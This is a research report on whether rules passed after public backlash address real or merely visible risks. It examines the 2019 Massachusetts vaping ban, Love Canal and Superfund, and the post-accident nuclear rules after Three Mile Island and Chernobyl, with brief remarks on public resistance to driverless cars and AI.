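# Does regulation driven by public backlash target real risks or visible ones? Evidence from nuclear power, GM crops, privacy and social media, and what it means for frontier AI

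## What does it mean for a rule to target a real risk or a visible one?

Governments often write new rules for a technology soon after the public turns against it, as they have with nuclear power, genetically modified crops, personal data and social media, and are now doing with artificial intelligence. Researchers have long asked whether such rules address the hazards that do the most harm or the ones that draw the most attention. A case from 2019 shows why the answer is rarely simple. WGBH (2019), a Boston broadcaster, reported that on 24 September Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts banned all sales of vaping products for four months because of an outbreak of lung illness whose cause doctors had not established. Three months later, in the *Transcript of December 20, 2019, Telebriefing* (2019), officials at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced a strong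 link between the illness and vitamin E acetate, an additive in cannabis cartridges that most patients had got from friends and dealers, not from shops.

### The terms

Backlash here means a fast rise in public hostility to a technology, strong enough that politicians feel they must respond. The political scientists Karen Alter and Michael Zürn use the word more narrowly, for resistance that seeks to return to an earlier state of affairs, adopts extraordinary goals and tactics, and has entered mainstream public debate. Johanna Speyer objects that this is hard to distinguish from older ideas of resistance. The broader meaning suits technology better because many people who turn against a product want it changed, rather than a return to life before it.

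Populist pressure is demand for action framed as ordinary people against an elite, here usually companies or experts. This follows Cas Mudde's *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), which defines populism as an ideology that splits society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. The University of Oslo's *Key definition* contrasts this moral split with the economic one in socialism. Jasmine Sun, who writes about technology, applies the idea to AI in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). The AI populists she describes see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", which billionaires are pushing onto an unwilling public. A backlash need not be populist. Parents frightened of a lung disease may just want the product blamed for it off the shelves. But when people are objecting to the elite, a safer product will not satisfy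 them.

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a reactor losing its coolant, even if it hasn't hurt anybody yet. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and that Waymo stressed that the incidents there involved no injuries or collisions.

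Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 50,000 people has an expected harm of 50 deaths a year, the same as a fault that reliably kills 50 people every year. Over ten years, though, the fault will kill 500 people, while there is a 99% chance that the accident never happens.

A real risk is one whose expected harm was large on the best evidence available when lawmakers wrote the rule. This report considers later evidence separately. People on every side of these disputes tend to call the harm that worries them most the real one. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on public resistance to AI, argues that technology companies feed the panic because fear and confusion divert attention from "real-world harms". Someone who worries mainly about an AI catastrophe would disagree about which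 harms are real. Defining real risk by expected harm does not end that disagreement, but it lets evidence bear on it, because the question becomes how likely and how large each harm is.

A visible risk is easy to picture, with identifiable victims, a recent event and someone to blame. The risk from driverless cars became visible in this way on 27 October 2025, when a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat who lived in a shop in the Mission District. Neighbours put up a memorial, and the following week the district's supervisor, Jackie Fielder, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on whether they want driverless cars (Axios, *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight*, 2025). KitKat's death made the danger much easier to imagine, but it is very weak evidence about how dangerous driverless cars are in general.

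Visibility and expected harm are separate scales, so a risk can be high on both, on one, or on neither.

| | Visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Real (large expected harm)** | Drunk driving | Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer years later |
| **Not real (small expected harm)** | Shark attacks on swimmers | Static shocks from a carpet |

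The top-left cell, for risks that are both real and visible, is easy to forget. Drunk driving kills a great many people, and news coverage of crashes is no reason to discount the public's anger about it. The 2019 lung illness seems to belong in the same cell. CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury* (2020) counts 2,807 hospital cases or deaths across all 50 states, including 68 confirmed deaths, and the median patient was 24 years old. So Baker was responding to a real and visible risk, whether or not his ban was a good response to it.

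### Five questions to put to a rule

Five questions help to separate a well-aimed rule from a badly aimed one.

1. Did the backlash shape the rule's content, or only its timing?
2. Was the hazard among the largest the technology posed, on the evidence of the day?
3. Does the rule act on the cause of the harm?
4. Is total harm lower after adding substitution harm, meaning harm from whatever people use instead of the thing the rule restricts?
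5. Which larger hazards does the rule leave alone?

Content and timing come first because a crisis can affect the law in very different ways. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) notes that it is commonplace to say crises spur new regulation. Wiener (2014), a co-author of that chapter, urged a conference on risk regulation to ask "not just whether, but how" they do so. *Policy Shock*, the book containing the chapter, describes responses ranging from cosmetic gestures that mask inaction to tighter standards and reorganised institutions. If an accident merely gets an old bill through the legislature, whoever drafted the bill deserves the credit or blame for its contents.

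Massachusetts seems to offer one rule of each kind. The outbreak set both the date and the content of the September ban, which covered flavoured and unflavoured nicotine and cannabis products, according to the governor's office announcement, *Governor Charlie Baker Declares Public Health Emergency*. In December the state moved to a permanent restriction on flavoured e-cigarettes, as the research review *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions* describes. CDC's investigation had pointed to an additive in cannabis cartridges, not to flavours, and the worry that flavours attract teenagers predated the outbreak. The December restriction therefore probably took its timing from the outbreak but its content from the older worry.

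Baker judged the size of the hazard fairly well. Cases of an unexplained illness that was putting young people in hospital rose sharply in August 2019 and peaked in September, the month he acted. It was reasonable to think this illness might be the worst harm from vaping, and he presented the ban as a pause while medical experts gathered information.

The ban does worse at targeting the cause of the illnesses. CDC reports that laboratories found vitamin E acetate in the lung fluid of 48 of 51 patients and in none of the healthy comparison group. Among patients with data on what they had vaped, 82% had used products containing THC, the psychoactive compound in cannabis. Among the half of those THC users who also gave a source, 78% named only informal ones, such as friends, dealers and online sellers, and 16% named only commercial ones. Closing the shops therefore left most of the suspect supply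 in place. In the ban's defense, CDC could not rule out other chemicals, and 14% of patients reported using only nicotine products. CDC also attributes part of the fall in cases to public awareness, which a governor's emergency declaration can raise. But cases fell nationally, so one state's ban cannot explain much of the decline.

The evidence is most divided on substitution. A nicotine user who cannot buy an e-cigarette can still buy cigarettes, and *Analysis of state portrayals of the risks of e-cigarette use* cites several studies in which higher e-cigarette prices led to more cigarette sales. *The Impact of Banning Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems on Combustible Cigarette Sales* compared states with and without bans, and associated a full ban with cigarette sales 7.5% higher than they would otherwise have been. Juul Labs, an e-cigarette maker with an interest in the result, funded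 that study, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study: Vape Bans Lead to More Smoking*. Another study, summarised in *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions*, found no change in cigarette sales around Boston after the temporary ban, but its area included parts of two neighbouring states that the ban did not cover, which would make any effect harder to detect. Some switching to cigarettes is plausible, but it is unclear how much the Massachusetts ban caused.

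The ban's obvious gap is the trade in illicit cannabis cartridges. Such a gap is not always a fault, because another law may already cover the hazard. CDC lists police action against illicit products among the likely reasons for the decline. A gap becomes a fault when the new rule takes up the public's attention and nobody addresses the remaining hazards.

### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical electric heater starts fires that kill 100 people a year. The fires are on the news, the maker is well known, and the legislature passes a rule that cuts these deaths to 50. But some families find the new heaters too expensive and go back to old coal stoves, whose fumes kill 80 more people a year. The minister can truthfully announce that deaths from heater fires have halved, even though total deaths have risen from 100 to 130.

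The rule does good only if the substitutes kill fewer than the 50 people it saves. A stricter rule that ended heater fires altogether would save 100 people, 20 more than the substitutes would kill if no more families switched to coal. That assumption seems optimistic.

With small changes, the example also shows why it matters what caused the fall in deaths and which risks the rule leaves alone. If smoke alarms were spreading at the same time and would have halved the fire deaths anyway, the rule saved nobody and its only effect was the 80 deaths. If the heaters also release a vapour that kills 300 people a year through lung disease, but the debate was about fires and the rule does not cover the vapour, total deaths have risen from 400 to 430.

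Actual cases are harder to judge because the harm a rule reduces and the harm it increases differ in severity. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes*, a review of the research, describes a survey of 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29. State flavour restrictions were associated with a 3.6 percentage point fall in daily vaping and a 2.2 point rise in daily smoking. By a simple calculation, the restrictions reduced total harm only if daily smoking is less than about 1.6 times as harmful as daily vaping (3.6 divided by 2.2), and most health researchers would put the ratio well above that. However, the survey can show only an association, and it covers only that age group.

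The same comparison between the risks something reduces and the risks it creates applies to much larger dangers, but the data are much worse, with no sales records from which to estimate either side. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* gives nuclear power as an example, since it can reduce the risk from climate change and increase the risk of nuclear war. Advanced AI is another example, since it could reduce a variety of risks and create new ones.

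### Two limits of the test

Hindsight is the first difficulty. It is a little unfair to fault Baker for missing a cause that the CDC announced with confidence only in December. We therefore answer the question about the size of the hazard using the evidence available at the time, but we can use later evidence for the questions about cause and total harm. A rule may have been a sensible decision even if its result was poor. But "nobody knew at the time" is a weak excuse for a government or company that deliberately avoided looking for evidence.

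Hindsight can mislead in a different way when disasters are rare. Suppose one rule halves a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe and another does nothing. After twenty years, there will most likely have been no catastrophe under either rule. Counting deaths would not show which rule reduced the risk, so any judgement has to rest on whether the rule acts on the mechanism that would cause the disaster.

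Some harms also cannot be measured in deaths or money. Speaking outside KitKat's shop, Fielder complained that "corporations make choices that impact our neighborhoods without our consent", as KALW's *Safety and labor concerns arise following Waymo killing of neighborhood cat* (2025) reports. Her complaint would stand even if driverless cars were proven to crash less often than human drivers. Sun writes that AI populists likewise do not much care whether Waymo's cars improve safety. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) calls being made to talk to an AI customer-support agent an affront to dignity, and manipulative chatbots an assault on liberty, but concedes that such arguments seem to have little political influence.

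Some people have long distrusted risk analysis itself, apart from the dispute over whether experts or the public judge risk better. Esty recalls in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of a 1995 book on trade-offs between risks, that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Clinton removed risk from the agency's list of guiding principles. Environmental leaders had reportedly asked for this because they thought risk analysis slowed regulation.

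Nobody has a defensible rate for converting lost consent into deaths, so it is better to list such harms beside the death count than to include them in it. The question about causes still applies to these harms. A county vote on driverless cars would give residents the say that Fielder wanted for them, whatever its effect on road safety. The freeway ban of November 2026 may have made the roads safer, but a state agency imposed it and the Mission District had no say.

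## Why would public pressure pull rules toward visible risks?

Anyone in San Francisco who thought about driverless cars in the week after KitKat's death probably thought of the cat too. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. This shortcut is reasonable for someone with no time to look up statistics, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when an event is memorable for another reason, such as heavy news coverage or a sympathetic victim.

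### Dread counts for more than deaths

Memory is only part of the explanation, because people also fear some ways of dying much more than others. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues describe asking three groups of lay people and a group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of them. The experts' ratings followed those estimates closely, and the lay people's only moderately. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts thought it much less risky.

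Part of the gap came from the number of deaths people expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year.

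The rest came from the character of the risk. Slovic's team could predict the students' and League members' scores almost perfectly from three things: how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and their own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. Ratings on nine such characteristics tended to move together in two groups. The first, dread, covers hazards that feel catastrophic, fatal and beyond one's control. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) reports that the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

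*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the original 1978 study with Americans recruited online in 2013 and found that the ranking of risks had hardly changed. Participants who considered only the risk of dying gave nuclear power an average of 64, behind handguns at 77 but ahead of smoking at 56 and motor vehicles at 50. However, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) confirmed the two clusters in the averaged answers of 382 people but found only modest support for them in individuals' answers. It also found that people who saw large benefits in an activity tended to see small risks in it. In a backlash, people who come to think a technology is useless may therefore start to think it is dangerous as well, without any new evidence of danger.

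Strong fear can also make people neglect probability, even though expected harm depends on both probability and severity. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people who read a vivid description of a cancer risk from arsenic in water offered about the same amount to remove it even if the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) adds that the same habit can make people treat a substantial risk as zero. The public may therefore demand too much protection from hazards it dreads and too little from hazards that cause little fear.

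### How fear spreads: Love Canal

Private fears lead to laws only after people voice them. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attribute this to availability cascades, self-reinforcing processes in which repeated public mention of a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more mentions.

A cascade is partly informational. Suppose a mother hears that the soil on her street is poisoned and keeps her children indoors. Her neighbour, who knows nothing about the soil, notices and does the same. A third family sees two worried households and follows them, although all three are relying on one rumour. A cascade is also partly reputational. A resident who doubts the rumour keeps quiet so as not to seem callous about children, and everyone else takes the silence for agreement. None of these people is being stupid.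 Kuran and Sunstein call people who start cascades on purpose, for selfish or unselfish reasons, "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples include environmental groups that publicise disasters and companies that publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits.

Their main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. Hooker covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the school board for $1, and a school and a neighbourhood went up around it. After several wet years, the canal overflowed in 1976. Early in 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but reported that the levels were not threatening.

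That June, Lois Gibbs, a housewife in the area, read frightening newspaper stories. She went door to door with a petition, became president of the homeowners' association and urged residents to report any change in their health, even a few extra pimples. The local health department gave residents blood counts without explaining them, so they relied on each other. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents understandably asked why a place too dangerous for toddlers was safe for them. Within weeks Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

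In 1979 researchers reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease to Congress, and anyone who questioned these figures risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Other scientists discredited the figures two years later. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents but had no control group. The same month, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Before the end of the year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites.

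Kuran and Sunstein say it is unproven that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. Later research mostly supports them for adults. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues traced about 6,000 former residents through 1996 and found 4% more deaths than state rates would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, 2008). They also found 5% fewer cancers than expected (*Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, 2009). Bladder and kidney cancers were more common than expected, but there were too few cases to rule out chance, and most of the group were still fairly young.

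However, Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, found a statistically significant rise in premature births among children born at Love Canal before the evacuation. So there was probably a real hazard, though a much smaller one than most Americans believed in 1980.

### What the Superfund law bought

By the 1990s, the law's list included well over a thousand sites besides Love Canal. In *How costly is "clean"?*, Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) estimated the costs and benefits of cleaning up 150 of them. At most of these sites, they expected the clean-up to prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer, at a cost of over $100 million per case prevented.

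The overall average looks much better. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, the same researchers calculated that cleaning all 150 sites would cost $2.2 billion and avert 731 cancers, or about $3 million per cancer averted. Both figures can be true because the cleanups averted many cancers at some sites and almost none at many others. If cleaning most sites averted fewer than 0.1 cases each, cleaning the 75 least dangerous averted fewer than eight in total, about 1% of all the cancers averted.

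The EPA did not explicitly consider how many people lived near a Superfund site, and it gave someone who might move there in future the same weight as someone already exposed, according to Viscusi and Hamilton's *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (1997). Congress deserves much of the blame, because in 1986 it told the EPA to pursue permanent remedies that met stringent standards. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* reports that researchers who examined decisions at 110 sites concluded that the agency had balanced benefits and costs as far as the law allowed.

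Counting only cancers also makes the programme look worse than it was, as Katherine Probst argues in *The Superfund Debate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Hamilton and Viscusi's book. At old mines, which are among the most expensive sites, the main danger is often lead, which damages the nervous system. Later evidence supports her. *Superfund Cleanups and Children's Lead Exposure* (Klemick, Mason and Sullivan, 2019) used two decades of blood tests from six states and found that clean-ups cut the risk of elevated blood lead by 8 to 18% among children within two kilometres of lead-contaminated sites.

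*The Developmental Consequences of Superfund Sites* (Persico, Figlio and Roth, 2020) compared Florida siblings whose exposure in the womb differed, often because a clean-up took place between the pregnancies. The more exposed siblings did substantially worse on cognitive and behavioural measures. In an earlier working paper by the same team, *Inequality Before Birth* (2016), the gap in diagnosed cognitive disability was 10 percentage points for families within a mile of a site. The effect is large, and comparing siblings removes many of the usual differences between families. This suggests that Superfund did considerably more good than anyone could show in the 1990s, though it does not justify the clean-ups of sites with hardly anyone nearby.

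Kuran and Sunstein also complain about priorities. They cite estimates that tobacco killed around 400,000 Americans a year and poor diet and inactivity another 300,000, and argue that a campaign on diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less than the cost of Superfund. That may be right, but their complaint assumes that Congress would otherwise have spent the money on diet and exercise, and there is little sign that it planned to.

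### Why lawmakers act fast

A politician who doubts the evidence for a risk can still have good reasons to act on it. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in the 1980s that voters punish losses more than they reward gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. After a frightening event, a quick, visible measure lets them do both.

When TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, for example, killing all 230 people on board, rumours of a bomb or missile spread at once. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that the responsible officials did not believe the rumours, but saying so would have seemed reckless. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after it was created, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that the measures caused deaths, because slower and more expensive flights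 push some travellers to drive, which is far more dangerous. If Clinton had rejected the measures and a bomb had then gone off, people would have blamed him, whereas few people would trace a car crash to airport security. This is why elected politicians give so little attention to substitution harm, which occurs when avoiding one risk exposes people to another. However, Kuran and Sunstein wrote before September 2001, and their account makes terrorism against airliners look like a smaller danger than it turned out to be.

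Speed also affects what goes into a law, because nobody can draft a complicated statute in a few weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. A window can open after a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Advocates know that windows close quickly, so they keep proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem comes along.

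Superfund fits Kingdon's account well. The EPA was already working on a bill for contaminated sites before Love Canal became national news, and the publicity got it through Congress. On the first of the five questions, the backlash seems to have determined the timing of the 1980 law more than its basic design. In Kingdon's account, a frightening event that is poor evidence of danger can still lead to a sound rule if specialists had one ready. But the rule they had ready may have little to do with the event, as with the Massachusetts restriction on flavoured e-cigarettes.

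### Who gains from the alarm

Some people support a rule because they profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle named this idea "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public, which the bootleggers could not have done.

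The theory is most useful for predicting what form a rule will take. Bootleggers want a law that closes legal shops without reducing the demand for alcohol. So a rule that both groups can support is likely to restrict one visible product while its substitutes stay on sale. A cigarette company can likewise gain from a vaping ban, and fossil-fuel interests had an obvious reason to lobby after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. Still, almost every rule makes money for somebody, so finding a bootlegger does not show that the Baptists were wrong about the hazard.

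### When anger is what a real risk needs

Companies also profit from the absence of rules, and public anger can then work against them. The cost of a safety rule usually falls on a few firms, which have a strong incentive to fight it, while the benefit is spread over millions of people who each gain a little and mostly don't notice. A hazard can therefore go unregulated for decades after experts have understood it. Public anger makes it dangerous for politicians to side with the firms. Kuran and Sunstein accept that availability campaigns often do good by forcing a debate on neglected problems.

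Even Love Canal is partly such a case. Before Gibbs began her campaign, consultants had recommended covering the canal with clay, sealing off the sump pumps in people's homes and installing drains to contain the waste. According to *Love Canal* (2009), a history from CHEJ, the environmental group that Gibbs later founded, the city only put window fans in a few contaminated houses. CHEJ is not a neutral source, but if its account is right, officials had an expert diagnosis and a fairly modest remedy, and did not act on either until residents organised. The premature births suggest that the delay did some harm.

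Tobacco is an even clearer example because the public was not angry about it. During the years of alarm over Love Canal, the federal government relied almost entirely on health warnings to reduce smoking while it subsidised tobacco farmers. So lawmakers do not automatically turn to the largest hazards when the public is calm. In any given case, the useful evidence is what specialists said before the focusing event. If they had documented the hazard and proposed a remedy, and an industry or a reluctant government had blocked that remedy, the backlash probably helped to correct a mistake.

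### Experts or the public?

Those who worry most about cascades want regulators to be more insulated from public opinion. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer proposed giving a small group of career civil servants the authority to set priorities across agencies. Kuran and Sunstein suggest better insulation for civil servants, along with peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks. Some people now want similarly insulated regulators for AI.

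Slovic replies that such experts have no neutral measure to apply. According to Science News' *Risky Business*, he argues that counting lost years of life gives more weight to the young, while counting deaths treats a quick death and a lingering one as equal. "Defining risk is thus an exercise in power", he says. On this view, people who dread nuclear power may know that it kills few people in a normal year, but object that nobody asked them, that others get the benefits, or that one accident could destroy a whole region. Fox-Glassman and Weber's finding that voluntariness and control contribute more to dread now than they did in the 1970s fits this reading.

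The legal scholar Dan Kahan, who has written with Slovic, goes further and argues that people's fears express their ideas about how society should work, so an agency that overrides those fears also overrides their values. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, accepts part of this argument, because cultural predispositions help determine which examples come to mind.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether experts judge risks more accurately than lay people. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that they do. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had tested accuracy directly, with 15 experts. This is a good reason to distrust experts' hunches, but a much weaker objection to an agency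 that collects death records and blood tests, because those measurements don't depend on anyone's hunch.

Beliefs about probability can also be tested against evidence, even when they are mixed with values. Someone can reasonably care more about one accident that kills 10,000 people than about 10,000 separate deaths, but how likely the accident is remains a factual question.

Researchers can also test whether the public will listen. Gayer, Hamilton and Viscusi (2002), in *The Market Value of Reducing Cancer Risk*, studied house prices near hazardous waste sites after the EPA released its risk estimates. The estimates were lower than residents had feared, and prices rose by an average of $56 to $87. The rise was tiny, but it was in the direction you would expect from sensible buyers. The Love Canal residents who got blood counts with no explanation learned nothing from them, so how officials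 present the figures may matter a great deal. If clear information can calm exaggerated fears, regulators have less need to be shielded from the people who hold them.

More data would not settle other parts of the dispute. Suppose one waste site gives each member of a family of four a 1 in 100 chance of cancer, and another gives each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected number of cancers is 0.04 at the first site and 10 at the second. Hamilton and Viscusi would clean up the second site first. Under Superfund, the EPA looked at the danger to each individual, which puts the family first, and Probst points out that Hamilton and Viscusi's approach can leave pollution in place if it would harm too few people. Researchers can estimate how many extra cancers would result from helping the family first, but they cannot show whether four people in serious danger, who never agreed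 to it, have a stronger claim than a million people in slight danger.

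## Did the nuclear backlash reduce harm?

Public hostility to nuclear power grew after three accidents. In 1979 some of the uranium fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned for days, and the wind spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

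In response, governments tightened the safety rules for operating reactors, and they also closed reactors or stopped building them. The safety rules addressed a real risk and seem to have reduced it. The closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity, but some estimates of those deaths are very unreliable.

### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

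The accident began with a minor fault. Some water pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators assumed it had. They thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

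President Carter appointed the 12-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. That October, it reported that equipment failures had started the accident but that badly trained staff had turned a minor incident into a serious one. According to the American Institute of Physics, the commission also blamed unclear procedures and organisations that had failed to learn from earlier incidents. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and somebody noticed in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

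The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, was also at fault. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a 1980 review by Congress's auditors, notes that the agency had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but considered most of them unimportant. The agency's licensing concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, even though an official risk study had found in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger. So the risk from small leaks and human error was real on the evidence of the day, and specialists had described it before the public was angry about it.

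GAO reports that several studies found the accident had a negligible effect on the physical health of workers and neighbours, though it demoralised them. The case for new rules therefore rested on the harm the same mistakes could cause in future.

### What the regulator and the industry changed

Most of the new rules were about people and procedures. The NRC required operators to train on simulators and companies to rewrite their emergency procedures so that staff could respond to instrument readings without first working out what had broken. Plants had to install instruments that showed directly whether a relief valve was open, and to put an engineer on every shift to advise the operators. The NRC also stationed inspectors at every plant and required evacuation plans for the surrounding ten miles. In *Three Mile Island*, the historian J. Samuel Walker calls the accident the most important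 event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. INPO also circulates reports of near misses, so operators in Pennsylvania learn about a fault in Ohio. The public never sees the grades, but the heads of the companies do, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because another meltdown at any plant could have closed every plant.

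INPO still needed a regulator's backing. It had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report, and the company's top executives left.

The backlash clearly created the pressure for these changes, but most of their content came from engineers and investigators who spent months finding out what had happened. The protest movement also deserves some credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that activists who fought plants such as Diablo Canyon in California had to become technical experts, and that their expertise challenged both the industry and its regulators.

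### Did running reactors become safer?

According to industry figures, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. By the end of that decade, most reactors went a whole year without one. The decline is encouraging because each shutdown strains the equipment and relies on back-up systems. But shutdowns are an indirect measure of safety, since a plant can also reduce them by making its automatic triggers less sensitive.

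The absence of another American meltdown is only limited evidence that the backlash made reactors safer. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores in that time, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. American reactors have run for roughly 4,700 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If their risk had matched the world average, the chance of no meltdown over that period would still have been about one in five.

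Safety and output improved together. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Across about 100 reactors, the increase equals the output of some 30 new ones, and much of it replaced fossil fuels. Better training and fewer breakdowns cannot explain the whole increase. Deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s, which led to changes in ownership, also made the plants more efficient. A 2014 study by Catherine Hausman found no detectable decline in safety as a result.

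The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, estimates that regulation costs an average nuclear plant about $60 million a year, or roughly three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. Strict safety enforcement can also shift production to dirtier plants. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut two nuclear plants over safety problems, and coal plants made up most of the lost electricity. The economist Edson Severnini found that particle pollution rose and that babies born in the most affected places weighed less. Total harm is still probably lower than it would have been without the safety rules.

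They also left gaps. The Nation describes how a Republican Congress turned against strict enforcement in the 1990s. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February. Neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's had caught the problem in time.

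### Chernobyl and the missing reactors

Chernobyl led to useful safety work too. Operator negligence and serious design flaws caused the accident, and engineers later upgraded the other reactors of the same type. Governments also promised to tell each other about accidents that could affect their neighbours. But the fear spread to countries whose reactors had quite different designs. In Finland, the share of people who viewed nuclear power positively fell from 35% to 22%.

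Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to measure what the world lost as a result. In the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, they found that the number of operating reactors grew more slowly after 1986, by about 0.3 reactors per country per year. Over 38 years, that adds up to 389 fewer reactors. They then used satellite data to estimate how much cleaner the air in the nearest city became when a nuclear plant opened, and put the gain at 816,058 life-years per plant. Multiplying the two figures gives a worldwide loss of about 318 million life-years, including 141 million in the United States.

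Makarin and colleagues call the paper preliminary and warn against taking the number literally. Their pollution data begin in 2001, and a plant that opened in 1990 might have replaced more or less coal than one that opened later. The calculation also multiplies 389 reactors by the health benefit of a whole plant. Many plants have two or more reactors, so this alone could make the total far too high.

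The largest doubt is about the estimate of 389, which compares growth before and after 1986 and so includes the effects of anything else that slowed construction after that date. Because a reactor takes many years to build, the number that opened in 1987 depended mostly on what companies ordered in the 1970s. Cancelled plans therefore don't easily explain an abrupt drop in openings right after the accident. Delays to half-built reactors could explain it, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the paper, reports longer construction delays in democracies.

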